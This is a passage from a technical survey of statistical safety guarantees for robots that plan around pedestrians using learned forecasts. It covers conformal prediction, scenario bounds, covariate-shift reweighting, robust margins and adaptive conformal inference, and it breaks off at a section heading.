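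The optimiser picks the manoeuvre with the shortest predicted stopping distance rather than a random one, so it picks the one whose distance the network underestimates most. This error exceeds the margin with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and averages about 25 centimetres.

This happens even though every manoeuvre in the example was in the calibration data. Each made up 1% of that data, but the optimiser picks the same one every time, so the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is 99%. The example is extreme because all the manoeuvres are equally good. If one were actually much better than the others, the network's errors would rarely change the choice.

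Conformal prediction requires exchangeable scores. The controller chooses a manoeuvre for its low predicted distance, so that manoeuvre's score is no longer exchangeable with scores from manoeuvres that were not chosen this way. The scenario bound allows the optimiser to fit its plan to the sampled cases, but it assumes that the errors have the same distribution for every plan. Here the error distribution depends on which manoeuvre the optimiser picks.

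Srinivasan and colleagues warn that planners using learned models may exploit the models' inaccuracies. Their MPC uses a larger error bound where a second network predicts that the dynamics model will be less accurate, so the optimiser has less to gain from plans that exploit the model's errors.

### Retraining the predictor on the certification data

Engineers may want to retrain the network regularly on everything the robot has recorded, including the calibration trajectories. The old threshold was computed for a network that is no longer in use, and a new threshold computed from the same trajectories is usually too small because the new network has trained on them.

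For example, suppose a linear model with 50 coefficients is fitted to 100 recorded cases and then calibrated on the same cases. Because the model has adapted to the noise in these cases, the standard deviation of its errors on them is about 0.7 times that of the noise. On new cases it is about 1.4 times. Errors in operation are therefore about twice as large as in calibration, and a margin meant to cover 95% of them covers about two-thirds, as in the earlier Gaussian example. A network that memorised its data would do much worse, because its calibration errors, and so its margin, would be close to zero.

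Both methods need data held out from training. If the network was trained on all the recordings, each stored error depends on the other recordings, so the errors are neither exchangeable with a future error nor independent draws from its distribution.

Leakage between training and calibration data can be subtle. Contreras and colleagues take one point from each trajectory for calibration and train on the rest of it. The calibration points are exchangeable with one another, but a point from a new pedestrian's walk is not exchangeable with them, because the networks have never trained on the rest of that walk. The effect seems to have been small in their main experiment, where the networks were small and the false-alarm rate was 4.4% for a target of 4%. It could be much greater with a large network.

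### A fallback takes over when planning fails

If the planner finds no solution, the robot has to use a fallback, such as braking. The guarantees of both methods hold only when the planner finds a solution, so they don't cover the fallback.

The robot's 5% is also a poor guide to how often the margin fails when the fallback starts. Planning tends to fail when a pedestrian is close or has strayed from the forecast, which is when large errors are likely. Suppose the planner fails in 10% of runs, including the 5% in which an error exceeds the margin. The margin then fails in half of the runs that use the fallback. Braking can also leave the robot in the middle of a path with people walking around it. If the robot never stopped there in the calibration runs, the engineers have no data on what happens when it resumes.

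A fallback that satisfies the original constraints avoids this problem. For example, Wang and colleagues' algorithm returns a plan that meets the constraints even when its search does not converge to an optimal one.

Contreras and colleagues instead switch to a cautious controller when their monitor raises an alarm. This controller assumes that the pedestrian may run in any direction at a known top speed. In one test, a simulated pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. The conformal controller of Lindemann and colleagues failed to avoid collisions because its margins were based on people who behaved normally. The switching controller avoided collisions in all 20 simulations. Using the cautious controller all the time was also safe, but the car never reached its goal.

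The calibration covers only false alarms, so the method doesn't limit how often the monitor misses dangerous behaviour. In the larger test, the monitor missed 19 of the 230 trajectories with dangerous behaviour (8.3%). A different kind of dangerous behaviour might cause less disagreement between the networks, and the monitor would then miss it more often.

### Certifying whole runs of the final controller

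The engineers can account for all six causes by certifying the complete controller instead, including the network, the margins, the optimiser's settings, the monitor and the fallback. They freeze it, make independent new runs under the intended conditions, with different people each time, and count the failures. The binomial bound from the previous section then gives an upper limit on the probability that the next run fails.

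Each run counts as one sample, so dependence between its steps does not invalidate the guarantee. The runs cover the states this controller visits, and they include its optimiser's choices, other people's reactions and every use of the fallback. The engineers froze the network before collecting the runs, so it cannot have trained on them.

The guarantee holds only if the test runs are like the runs in operation. People may change their behaviour after the test, for example by walking closer to the robot once they learn that it always stops.

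As in the previous section, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that the number of independent samples needed to detect a violation rate ν must grow in proportion to 1/ν, so a better analysis of independent samples can't avoid this. It also notes that this sampling finds too few failures to characterise the conditions that cause them.

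If people react to the robot, the engineers can't use recordings for these runs. They need a simulator or real encounters with a robot that they have not yet certified. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) certifies robots from whole simulated runs and calculates how the bounds weaken with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between simulated and real costs, which takes real runs to measure. If failure means that the cost exceeds a fixed limit and this distance is 3%, a 1% bound on the probability of failure in the simulator becomes a 4% bound in reality.

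The test also certifies only the frozen controller. If the engineers retrain the network every week, they need 299 new runs a week to keep a 1% certificate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states the same restriction for conformal thresholds, which are valid for the policy they were calibrated under but not directly for the next one.

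## What can still be guaranteed when the shift comes from outside and is limited?

When a shift comes from the weather or a denser crowd rather than from the controller, the engineers can't do 299 new test runs for every combination of conditions. They can still keep a guarantee by reweighting their existing recordings if they know which situations have become more common. If they know only how large the shift may be, they can instead choose a margin that covers every shift up to that size.

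### Reweighting the recordings

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend conformal prediction to cases where each situation x occurs more or less often than before, but the outcomes in any given situation are as likely as they were. For the robot, x is what it has seen of a pedestrian when it makes a forecast. The likelihood ratio w(x) is how many times as common x is in operation as in calibration. When the robot meets a new pedestrian in situation x, the i-th recording has the weight

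pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_N) + w(x)).

The threshold is the lowest score for which the recordings with scores up to that value have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The denominator of each weight includes the new pedestrian's own w(x), so the recordings' weights add up to less than 1. If they add up to less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite. If w is constant, each weight is 1/(N + 1) and the threshold is the ordinary conformal one.

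The proof differs from the ordinary one in one step. If the data are exchangeable, then given all N + 1 walks in a random order, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each walk's probability of being the new one is proportional to its w, so its score must be weighted in the same proportion.

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 recorded pedestrians were running children, and every child strayed further from the forecast than any adult did. The ordinary threshold, the 1,901st smallest score, is the smallest of the children's scores. At a new site where children make up 20% of pedestrians instead of 5%, nearly every child exceeds it, and the failure probability is about 20%. Weighting counts each child 0.20/0.05 = 4 times and each adult 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 times. The threshold rises to the 1,976th smallest score, which is the 76th smallest of the children's. A new child exceeds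 it with probability 25/101, so the failure probability falls to 0.20 × 25/101 = 4.95%.

Uneven weights make the threshold less precise. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 1,357 for this example instead of 2,000. Tibshirani and colleagues found that the coverage of weighted conformal prediction varied about as much as the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction with a sample of the effective size.

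### When the ratio is an estimate

The engineers rarely know w. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration situations from operating ones. If the classifier gives situation x a probability p of coming from operation, the estimate of w(x) is p/(1 − p), up to a constant factor that cancels out of the weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. They resampled the test data to create a shift, which lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. The conditions were favourable, since x had only five dimensions and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that a point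 came from the shifted data, which made the ratio infinite, so they kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The random forest's intervals varied more in length, and some were much longer.

The classifier needs situations from the new site but no outcomes. This helps when outcomes are hard to collect, for example when an engineer has to drive a robot to learn how it responds. It helps less with pedestrians, because a camera that records the situation also records where the person is two seconds later, so the engineers could calibrate on the new recordings directly.

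A few large weights can make the method useless. Suppose the weights of the 2,000 recordings sum to 2,000. The threshold is then infinite for any new pedestrian whose situation is more than about 105 times as common in operation as in calibration. If a situation never occurs in the calibration distribution, the ratio is undefined.

Large ratios also weaken calibration-conditional guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one situation in 2,000 and 0.99 for the rest. Under some bounds, the calibration set then counts as 21 times smaller, or about 95 recordings instead of 2,000. The rule of thumb above gives an effective size of about 1,670, because the large ratio is so rare. The paper's guarantee uses the weighted threshold at a stricter level and extends to estimated ratios.

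Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) object in *Robust Validation* that likelihood ratios are hard to estimate in high dimensions and that a pure covariate shift is no more plausible than any other kind. If people hurry in the rain and the network's input x doesn't include the weather, the same x leads to different outcomes when it rains, and reweighting by x can't correct for that.

Part of the objection can be answered when the shift has a simple cause. If only the density of the crowd has changed, and people at any given density behave as before, the engineers only need to estimate how much more or less likely each crowd density is under the new conditions. That is a ratio for one number per recording instead of for a whole movement history. Tibshirani and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind.

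### Covering every shift up to a given size

Engineers can use robust conformal prediction without knowing what has changed. Cauchois and colleagues assume only that the operating distribution Q lies within a chosen distance ρ of the calibration distribution P. They measure the distance by an f-divergence, the average over P of f(q/p), where q/p is the likelihood ratio of Q to P and f is a chosen convex function with f(1) = 0.

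Let g(b) be the lowest probability that any permitted Q can give to an event with probability b under P. The engineers find the b for which g(b) = 1 − α, then set a threshold that the score stays within with probability b under P. This is the conformal threshold with rank (N + 1)b, rounded up. Cauchois and colleagues prove that b depends on f, ρ and α but not on the shape of P, so a one-dimensional search is enough to find it.

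*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives the solution directly for the total variation distance. For a shift of size ε, b = 1 − α + ε, by the total-variation bound from the previous section. If the robot's engineers allow for a shift of 0.02, b is 97% and the rank is 2,001 × 0.97, rounded up, so the threshold moves from the 1,901st to the 1,941st smallest score.

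| Allowed shift (total variation) | Coverage needed in calibration | Threshold among 2,000 scores | Fewest trajectories for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1,901st | 19 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 1,941st | 33 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 1,981st | 99 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 1,999th | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | 100% | infinite | no number is enough |

If forecast errors in one direction were Gaussian, allowing for a shift of 0.02 would raise the margin from 1.96 to 2.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.049 would raise it to 3.29. Heavier tails would make both increases larger. Zhao and colleagues point out that no finite margin is enough once the allowed shift reaches the target failure probability, because the shift could then place 5% of pedestrians arbitrarily far from their forecasts.

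They also note that dividing the target over H time steps limits the allowed shift to α/H, which is 0.25% for the robot's 20 separate thresholds. But this limit comes from allowing for the shift separately at each step. Because the whole run is a single event, the engineers can instead certify a 3% failure probability for the run in calibration, or 0.15% per step, and add the 2% shift once. This takes at least 666 trajectories.

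The same subtraction works for a scenario plan. To keep a 5% limit under a shift of 0.02, the engineers certify 3%, for which the explicit formula requires 3,588 scenarios instead of the 2,153 needed for 5%. With their 2,000 scenarios they could certify just under 3.9%, so the 5% limit would still hold under a shift of up to about 0.011.

### The choice of distance

The change from 5% to 20% children is a total variation shift of 0.15, so no finite margin covers every shift of that size. Another choice, f(z) = ½(z − 1)², gives the χ²-divergence, for which

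g(b) = b − √(2ρb(1 − b)).

The same change has a χ²-divergence of about 0.24. Solving for b gives 99.56%, so the threshold is the 1,993rd smallest score. The threshold is finite because the χ²-divergence grows quickly when a rare event becomes many times more common, and no permitted Q can make an impossible event possible. It is higher than the 1,976th score from the weighted method, which also uses the fact that the shift consists of more children.

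Zhao and colleagues use total variation in a runtime monitor, which predicts during a run whether the system will still meet its requirement. In one simulation, an F-16 must stay above 60 feet. Random noise in its altitude has a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 in operation. The target coverage was 80%. Allowing for a shift of 0.142 moved the threshold from the 1,601st to the 1,885th of 2,000 scores. Over 50 repetitions, the monitor reached 80% coverage only when it allowed for the shift. A second monitor, which first bounds the forecast errors and then computes the worst case, reached 80% without allowing for the shift because it was already overly cautious.

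Total variation distance measures how much probability moves but not how far it moves. Zhao and colleagues also simulate a robot arm that picks up a box from a random point in a square 20 centimetres wide. In operation, they shift the square by one centimetre along both axes. The total variation distance between the two distributions of starting points is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, although the arm's task has hardly changed.

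The Wasserstein distance is instead the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, here 1.4 centimetres. A stricter version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, is the largest distance that any of the probability must move. If this largest distance is at most three centimetres for the forecast errors, the engineers can keep the guarantee by adding three centimetres to the ordinary threshold, however many pedestrians have changed their behaviour.

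A result by Liviu Aolaritei and co-workers covers both kinds of shift at once. Every score may grow by up to a fixed amount, and a small fraction may change arbitrarily. If the amount is three centimetres and the fraction is 0.02, the robot's threshold is the 1,942nd smallest score plus three centimetres.

### Scenario plans for a set of distributions

A scenario program can allow for small movements in the same way. If the engineers widen every recorded path by three centimetres on each side, the plan is safe on any path within three centimetres of a recorded one. The scenario bound, with the same 40 variables, still holds for any Q within three centimetres of P in ∞-Wasserstein distance.

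Distributionally robust optimisation goes further and requires the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), this set is a ball around the recorded samples, whose radius controls how cautious the plan is. At radius zero, the method optimises for the samples alone. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2018) applies the same idea to chance constraints.

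The radius limits the average movement, so in the worst distribution in the ball, all the movement is concentrated on the paths closest to a violation. If the radius is one centimetre, 1,900 of the 2,000 paths can stay where they are while the other 100 move by 20 centimetres each. To keep the failure probability at 5%, the plan therefore needs an average spare distance of 20 centimetres on the 100 paths that come closest to a violation. An ∞-Wasserstein radius of one centimetre would require only one extra centimetre.

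The optimisation also becomes larger, because which 100 paths come closest depends on the plan. If the plan has to be safe on all the recorded paths, the requirement stays convex but adds one variable per path and one more overall, so the robot's program grows from 40 variables to 2,041. Allowing violations on some recorded paths makes the optimisation even harder.

In return, the guarantee no longer depends on the number of decision variables or on how the optimiser found the plan. It holds for any plan that meets the constraint, as long as the operating distribution is inside the ball. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) states the same condition for learned decision rules.

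The ball has to be large enough to cover the sampling error as well as the shift. *Tractable reformulations of DRO problems over structured optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) states that balls that contain the true distribution with a stated probability are subject to a curse of dimensionality. With N recordings in m dimensions, the necessary radius shrinks roughly as N^(−1/m). A pedestrian's path over 20 steps has 40 coordinates, so halving the radius would take about 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) times as many recordings. The scenario approach avoids this problem because it certifies one plan without estimating the whole distribution.

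### Generating data for the new conditions

If the shift is large, a margin that covers every possible shift will be too wide to use. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, first reduce the shift by generating calibration data for the current conditions. Their method assumes that the robot can measure a quantity that describes those conditions, such as traffic density:

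1. Before deployment, they train a conditional diffusion model on forecast errors from several environments. This is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples and takes the measured quantity as an input.
2. During the run, the robot measures the quantity, and the model generates 500 to 1,000 sets of forecast errors for it.
3. The robot computes a conformal threshold from these errors, with one score per run that covers all times, forecast distances and agents.
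4. It raises the threshold to allow for the difference between the generated errors and the real ones, then plans with MPC as before.

If the allowance is large enough and the planner finds a solution at every step, the run is safe with the target probability.

The experiments used the ORCA simulator, with a two-lane corridor where the robot has to pass two other agents. In ten test environments, the agents were slightly faster than in the original calibration data, and their destinations shifted sideways in equal steps from one environment to the next. The destination ranges of neighbouring environments did not overlap, so the total variation distance between their destination distributions was as large as possible. The diffusion model was trained on five of the environments. Of the other five, four lay between the training environments and one lay just outside their range.

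The target coverage was 90%. The earlier controller of Lindemann and colleagues, calibrated in a single environment, often violated the safety distance when it followed its first plan to the end. Using generated data without an allowance also led to violations. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage had fallen. Rahaman and colleagues report near-perfect safety and the target coverage in all ten environments for the two versions with an allowance. One allowance was estimated from test data, and the other was computed from a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's error.

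The theory bounds the Wasserstein distance based on squared movements (W₂), but the controller treats this bound as an ∞-Wasserstein distance and adds it to the threshold. The 90% guarantee does not follow, because a W₂ distance of r still allows a few errors to grow by much more than r. The result of Aolaritei and co-workers could repair the guarantee. At most 5% of the errors can move by more than 4.5r, so a valid threshold would be roughly the 95% quantile of the errors on the generated data plus 4.5r, rather than the 90% quantile plus r.

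The bound also uses a constant that Rahaman and colleagues estimate by taking the largest value among random pairs of samples. This estimate can be too low. The bound covers each forecast error separately, but the score is the largest of many errors, so it depends on how they occur together. The good results in the simulator are evidence that the allowance was sufficient there, but they don't show that the bound would be sufficient elsewhere.

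Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step, and generating the data raised the total to as much as half a second. Rahaman and colleagues compare this with a limit of one second, but their simulation has eight steps per second, or one every 125 milliseconds. A robot could avoid the delay by generating new data only when the conditions change.

### Where the radius comes from

All the robust methods need a limit on the shift. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this limit, the radius, cannot be known without prior knowledge, and suggest that engineers could tune it from experience.

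Cauchois and colleagues derive a radius from the variation within the calibration data. Among subsets that contain at least a chosen share of the data, they look for those where the predictor does worst, and raise the threshold until it covers 95% of the outcomes in them. For the robot, the engineers could sort the 2,000 walks by crowd density and require 95% coverage in every band of at least 400 neighbouring walks. This relies on future conditions resembling some part of the past. Cauchois and colleagues call the method well motivated but heuristic, and it can't account for weather that the recordings don't include.

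Zhao and colleagues estimate the shift from data to test their monitor. In the robot-arm simulation, they compute scores for 800 trajectories from each distribution, fit a smooth density to each set of scores and measure the distance between the two densities. This is reasonable for an experiment but a poor way to obtain a guarantee. With 800 scores, the measured distribution is only within about 4.8 percentage points of the true one, at 95% confidence. A radius that includes this uncertainty would use up almost all of the robot's 5% target even if there were no shift. The 800 trajectories from the shifted distribution could instead serve as a new calibration set, with the 761st smallest score as the threshold and no radius.

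Robust margins are therefore most useful when the engineers have no data from the new conditions but can justify a limit on the shift in some other way. For example, a manufacturer might know from its tolerances that a sensor's readings will be off by at most two centimetres. If the limit depends on how the controller behaves, a fixed radius is not enough, so *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) makes the radius a function of the controller.

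With total variation, each 0.01 of shift beyond the chosen radius adds at most one percentage point to the failure probability. If engineers aim for a 5% failure probability and allow for a shift of 0.02 but meet one of 0.06, the probability is at most 9%. An ∞-Wasserstein radius gives no such limit. If errors grow by one centimetre more than the engineers allowed for, the additional risk is the probability that an error was less than a centimetre below the threshold, which could be tiny or very large.

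Too large a radius slows the robot or leaves it without a plan. Increasing the radius can therefore make an unsafe run more likely if the planning failures it causes outnumber the additional forecast errors it covers.

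## What does correcting the bound during operation guarantee?

A robust margin depends on a radius that engineers often have to guess. Once the robot is running, though, it sees one step after each forecast where the pedestrian went and whether the margin was large enough. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to keep adjusting the margin. Their guarantee makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even if the weather changes, pedestrians react to the robot, or the controller steers into situations the network forecasts badly. But it covers only how often the margin is large enough on average over many steps.

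### The update rule and its proof

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) sets the margin as before, from the sorted list of past errors, but lets the error level vary. Let α_t be the working level at step t, so that the margin covers all but a fraction α_t of past errors. After the step, let err_t be 1 if the new error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. The next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

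where α is still the target and γ is a step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the margin. A step without a miss raises the level by 0.05 points, which narrows it. It takes 19 steps without a miss to undo one miss, so the level holds steady only if the robot misses at one step in 20.

The level moves by less than γ at a time. If it falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, so the next step can't be a miss and the level rises. If it rises above 1, the prediction region becomes empty, so the next step must be a miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

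Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses),

and dividing by γT gives

miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The numerator is at most 1 + γ in absolute value, so the miss rate approaches α as T grows. The calculation involves no probabilities, so it holds for every sequence of errors, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm.

With α₁ = 5% and γ = 0.01, the miss rate differs from the target by at most 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and about 1 point after 10,000. The bound is this wide mainly because it also covers missing too rarely, which makes the robot slow but not unsafe. The miss rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), a much smaller amount that follows from the lower limit on α_{T+1}.

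| Steps | Largest gap in either direction | Largest excess of misses | Most misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | more than 100 points | 30 points | 7 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 points | 0.6 points | 56 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 points | 0.06 points | 506 |

A larger γ reacts faster to a change but makes the margin swing more. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to forecast the daily volatility of stocks, aiming for 90% coverage. Over two-year windows, coverage varied around 90% only about as much as chance would produce. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, such as the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They show four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

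### What an average over time is worth

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls average coverage over the data stream weaker than the usual guarantee. Even a rule that ignores the data can satisfy it. If the robot uses an infinite margin at 19 steps out of 20 and no margin at the twentieth, its miss rate is at most 5%, but it stands still most of the time and then drives as if nobody were there. ACI does better in practice because it sets its margins from recent errors, but the theorem alone doesn't rule out such behaviour.

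Misses can also cluster in the most dangerous moments, because ACI widens the margin only after a miss. If the pedestrian starts to behave erratically and every error is larger than any before, the working level drops from 5% to 4.05%, 3.1%, 2.15%, 1.2%, 0.25% and finally −0.7%. The margin becomes infinite only after six misses in a row. It then stays infinite for fourteen steps, so the miss rate over these 20 steps is 30%.

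The average miss rate over steps also has to be converted into a rate per run. Over 50 runs of 20 steps, the bound allows 56 misses, which is enough for one in every run. With a target of 0.25% per step and γ = 0.01, 1,000 runs can contain at most 51 misses, so at most 51 runs can contain one. This limit is close to the robot's 5% and doesn't require exchangeability. However, a single miss then pushes the level below zero for about 300 steps, or 15 runs, which makes the margin infinite, and the robot can't plan with an infinite margin. With γ = 0.0001, the margin barely reacts to a miss, and the limit rises to 76 runs.

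### An adaptive planner

The fixed-threshold planner of Lindemann and colleagues needs recorded trajectories and assumes that pedestrians ignore the robot. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, keep its distance constraint but learn the margins during the run, from the agent the robot is facing. At every step, the controller does the following:

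1. It measures all positions and forecasts the agent's next H positions.
2. It checks the old forecasts of the present position. The forecast made three steps ago, for example, updates the working level for three-step forecasts.
3. It recomputes the threshold for each forecast distance from recent errors at that distance.
4. It solves the planning problem with these thresholds and applies the first input.

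If the planner finds a solution at every step, the probability of keeping the required distance, averaged over T steps, is at least 1 − α − (α₁ + γ)/(γT). As in the fixed-threshold proof, only the one-step thresholds matter. The theorem limits only the average failure probability, although Dixit and colleagues set out to limit it at every step.

They also replace the infinite margin, which no planner can satisfy, with the largest error that is physically possible in one step. This could be practical for the robot. A pedestrian running at 4.5 metres per second covers 56 centimetres in an eighth of a second, so a disk of that radius around their present position contains every place they could be one step later.

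The planner was tested on a simulated drone that had to dodge a flying frisbee. The drone replanned 20 times a second and looked ten steps ahead, with thresholds computed from the last 30 measurements, which covered 1.5 seconds. Each method was tested on 1,000 flights at a target of 2.5%.

| Margin from | Flights with a solution | Frisbee avoided in those flights | Average closest distance, relative to the adaptive planner |
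|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thresholds | 83.8% | 99.2% | 1 |
| Resampled past errors | 87.4% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Gaussian approximation | 97.1% | 100% | 1.8 |

The adaptive planner gave the frisbee the least room, which Dixit and colleagues present as avoiding the conservatism of the other methods. But it found a solution and dodged the frisbee in only about 83% of flights, compared with 97% for the Gaussian margin. They attribute the planning failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions when γ is too large. The theorem does not cover those flights. It would also guarantee little for the others, because a frisbee passes within seconds. For a 60-step flight with γ = 0.01, it allows an excess of nearly 6 points over the 2.5% target.

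Another way to shrink the region is to make it asymmetric. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines adaptive updates with quantile intervals because equal margins on both sides can be wider than necessary.

### Adjusting the controller's caution directly

An adaptive region grows after any forecast error, including one about a person on the far side of the square. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore drop prediction regions and adjust the decisions themselves. A single number λ sets how aggressively the robot behaves. After each step, the robot observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, for example 1 if it came too close to someone, and updates

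λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is a step size. The proof adds up the updates as for ACI, but it needs something to replace the infinite margin, which made a miss impossible. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the decisions are "eventually safe". This means there is a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than ε, whatever other people do. Allowing K steps instead of one gives a moving robot time to get out of the way. The average loss after t steps is then at most

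ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

They describe the guarantee as requiring no assumptions about the world. For a robot, though, eventual safety is an assumption about the world, because a person can walk into a robot that has stopped. They acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist and that checking for one requires knowledge of the application.

One experiment tested the method on a video of a busy campus crossing, with a simulated robot planning a path among the recorded pedestrians. The planner minimised the distance to the goal minus λ times the distance to the nearest forecast pedestrian, so in this experiment a larger λ meant more caution. The robot adjusted λ to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. Coming within about 0.8 metres of a person counted as a collision.

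| Planner | Time to cross | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Adaptive regions, fastest updates | 24.7 s | yes | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
| Direct adjustment, slowest updates | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Direct adjustment, fastest updates | 16.2 s | no | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
| Always cautious | never | no | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

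With adaptive regions, an error about a distant pedestrian often left the robot with no path, so it stood still and recorded pedestrians sometimes walked into it. Direct adjustment was faster and avoided collisions at three of the four update speeds tested.

The guarantee does not explain why the runs were safe, because a planner can meet the two-metre target on average and still collide. The planner that ignored people did so, with an average distance of 4.1 metres. The theorem also allows a loss of 1 for each step spent within two metres of someone and 0 otherwise, which would be closer to what a user wants. The comparison covers only one scene, with one start and one goal.

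### Recalibrating while the predictor is being retrained

A retrained network needs a new threshold, computed from data it has not trained on. Scoring forecasts online supplies such data, because the network forecasts each outcome before it happens. The ACI proof also allows the network to change at every step. But if the past errors come from an older network, the margin can be wrong for a while after each update.

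*Neural Barriers* (2026) trains the next model in the background while the current one runs. At each update, the system empties its calibration set and refills it with measurements that the new model has not trained on. These measurements later train the next model, so each one is used for both calibration and training, but never for the same model. The calibration set is empty just after each update, so the controller needs some other margin until the set holds the 19 scores that a 5% level requires.

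*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) considers a model of the system's own dynamics that adapts continuously, such as a neural network that learns how wind affects a quadcopter. The controller can't measure the model's error directly, because that would require the exact acceleration at each instant, but it can measure how far the state has drifted from the model's prediction over a stretch of time. The score is the largest such drift over any part of the last planning horizon, computed with the model versions in use at the time.

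A bound on accumulated drift also gives a bound on the error at each instant if there is a known limit on how fast the error can change. For example, if the velocity drifts by at most 0.1 m/s and the error in acceleration changes by at most 5 m/s² per second, that error never exceeds 1 m/s². The basic method does not need this assumption about the disturbance.

A prediction for the next 20 steps can be checked only 20 steps later, so Cherenson and Panagou keep 20 separate thresholds and update them in turn. In the long run, the bound holds for the whole planning horizon at least 95% of the time, and the system is safe at that rate if the planner always finds a solution. However, each threshold is updated only once every 20 steps, so the guarantee tightens slowly. With a step size of one-tenth of the largest possible score, the coverage gap is at most 1.1 points after 1,000 updates. But after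 1,000 time steps, each threshold has had only 50 updates, and the guarantee allows a gap of up to 22 points. Cherenson and Panagou demonstrate the method on a simulated quadcopter in changing wind.

The threshold can also determine when the model is retrained. *Conformal Online Learning of Deep Koopman Linear Embeddings* (2025) updates a learned dynamics model only when its prediction error over several steps exceeds an adaptive conformal threshold.

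### When one failure ends the run

A guarantee on the long-run failure rate suits a factory robot that sometimes drops an item. In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt and kept its average share of failed grasps within the 5% target. But a robot that hits a pedestrian can't make up for the collision by operating safely afterward. This is the main objection to ACI in safety-critical control, and researchers have answered it in several ways.

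Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that ACI makes the same update after a near miss as after a catastrophe. They replace err_t with err_t × (1 + β × cost), where the cost measures the severity of a constraint violation from 0 to 1. With α = 5%, γ = 0.01 and β = 5, a miss with zero cost still lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, but a miss with a cost of 1 lowers it by 5.95. The larger update takes the level from 5% to below zero in one step, which sets the margin to its maximum.

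Adding up these updates shows that the miss rate plus β times the average cost of misses is at most α in the long run. If every miss had the greatest severity, at most 0.83% of steps could be misses. Wu and colleagues report fewer and less costly violations than with standard ACI in all their experiments. The stronger correction still comes after the first violation, so it helps a system that can recover from one, such as a system that has briefly left its permitted temperature range.

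A limit on the miss rate within each run would address the objection more directly. *When World Models Lie* (2026) combines ACI with a cap on the margin, calibrated on whole recorded runs. With high probability, the fraction of steps in a new run at which the error exceeds the margin is at most the sum of the target miss rate, a tolerance from the calibration, and a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. With 5% for both the target and the tolerance and a step size of 0.05, the limit is 12% for a run of 1,000 steps, but above 100% for the robot's 20 steps. The new run must also be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which is the assumption ACI was meant to avoid.

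Engineers can instead count an event that comes before the accident. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a network that estimates how safe the present state is, and a filter that overrides the robot's ordinary policy when the predicted value is too low. In the long run, at least a fraction 1 − α of the steps that follow the ordinary policy keep the estimated value above a positive threshold. A value below the threshold is a warning, and the robot may still recover. Early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones, so the guarantee is most useful to the owner of a robot that performs thousands of tasks and least useful to the people who encounter it on the first day. The guarantee also applies to the network's estimate of safety, which may be wrong.

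### Switching to a safe controller

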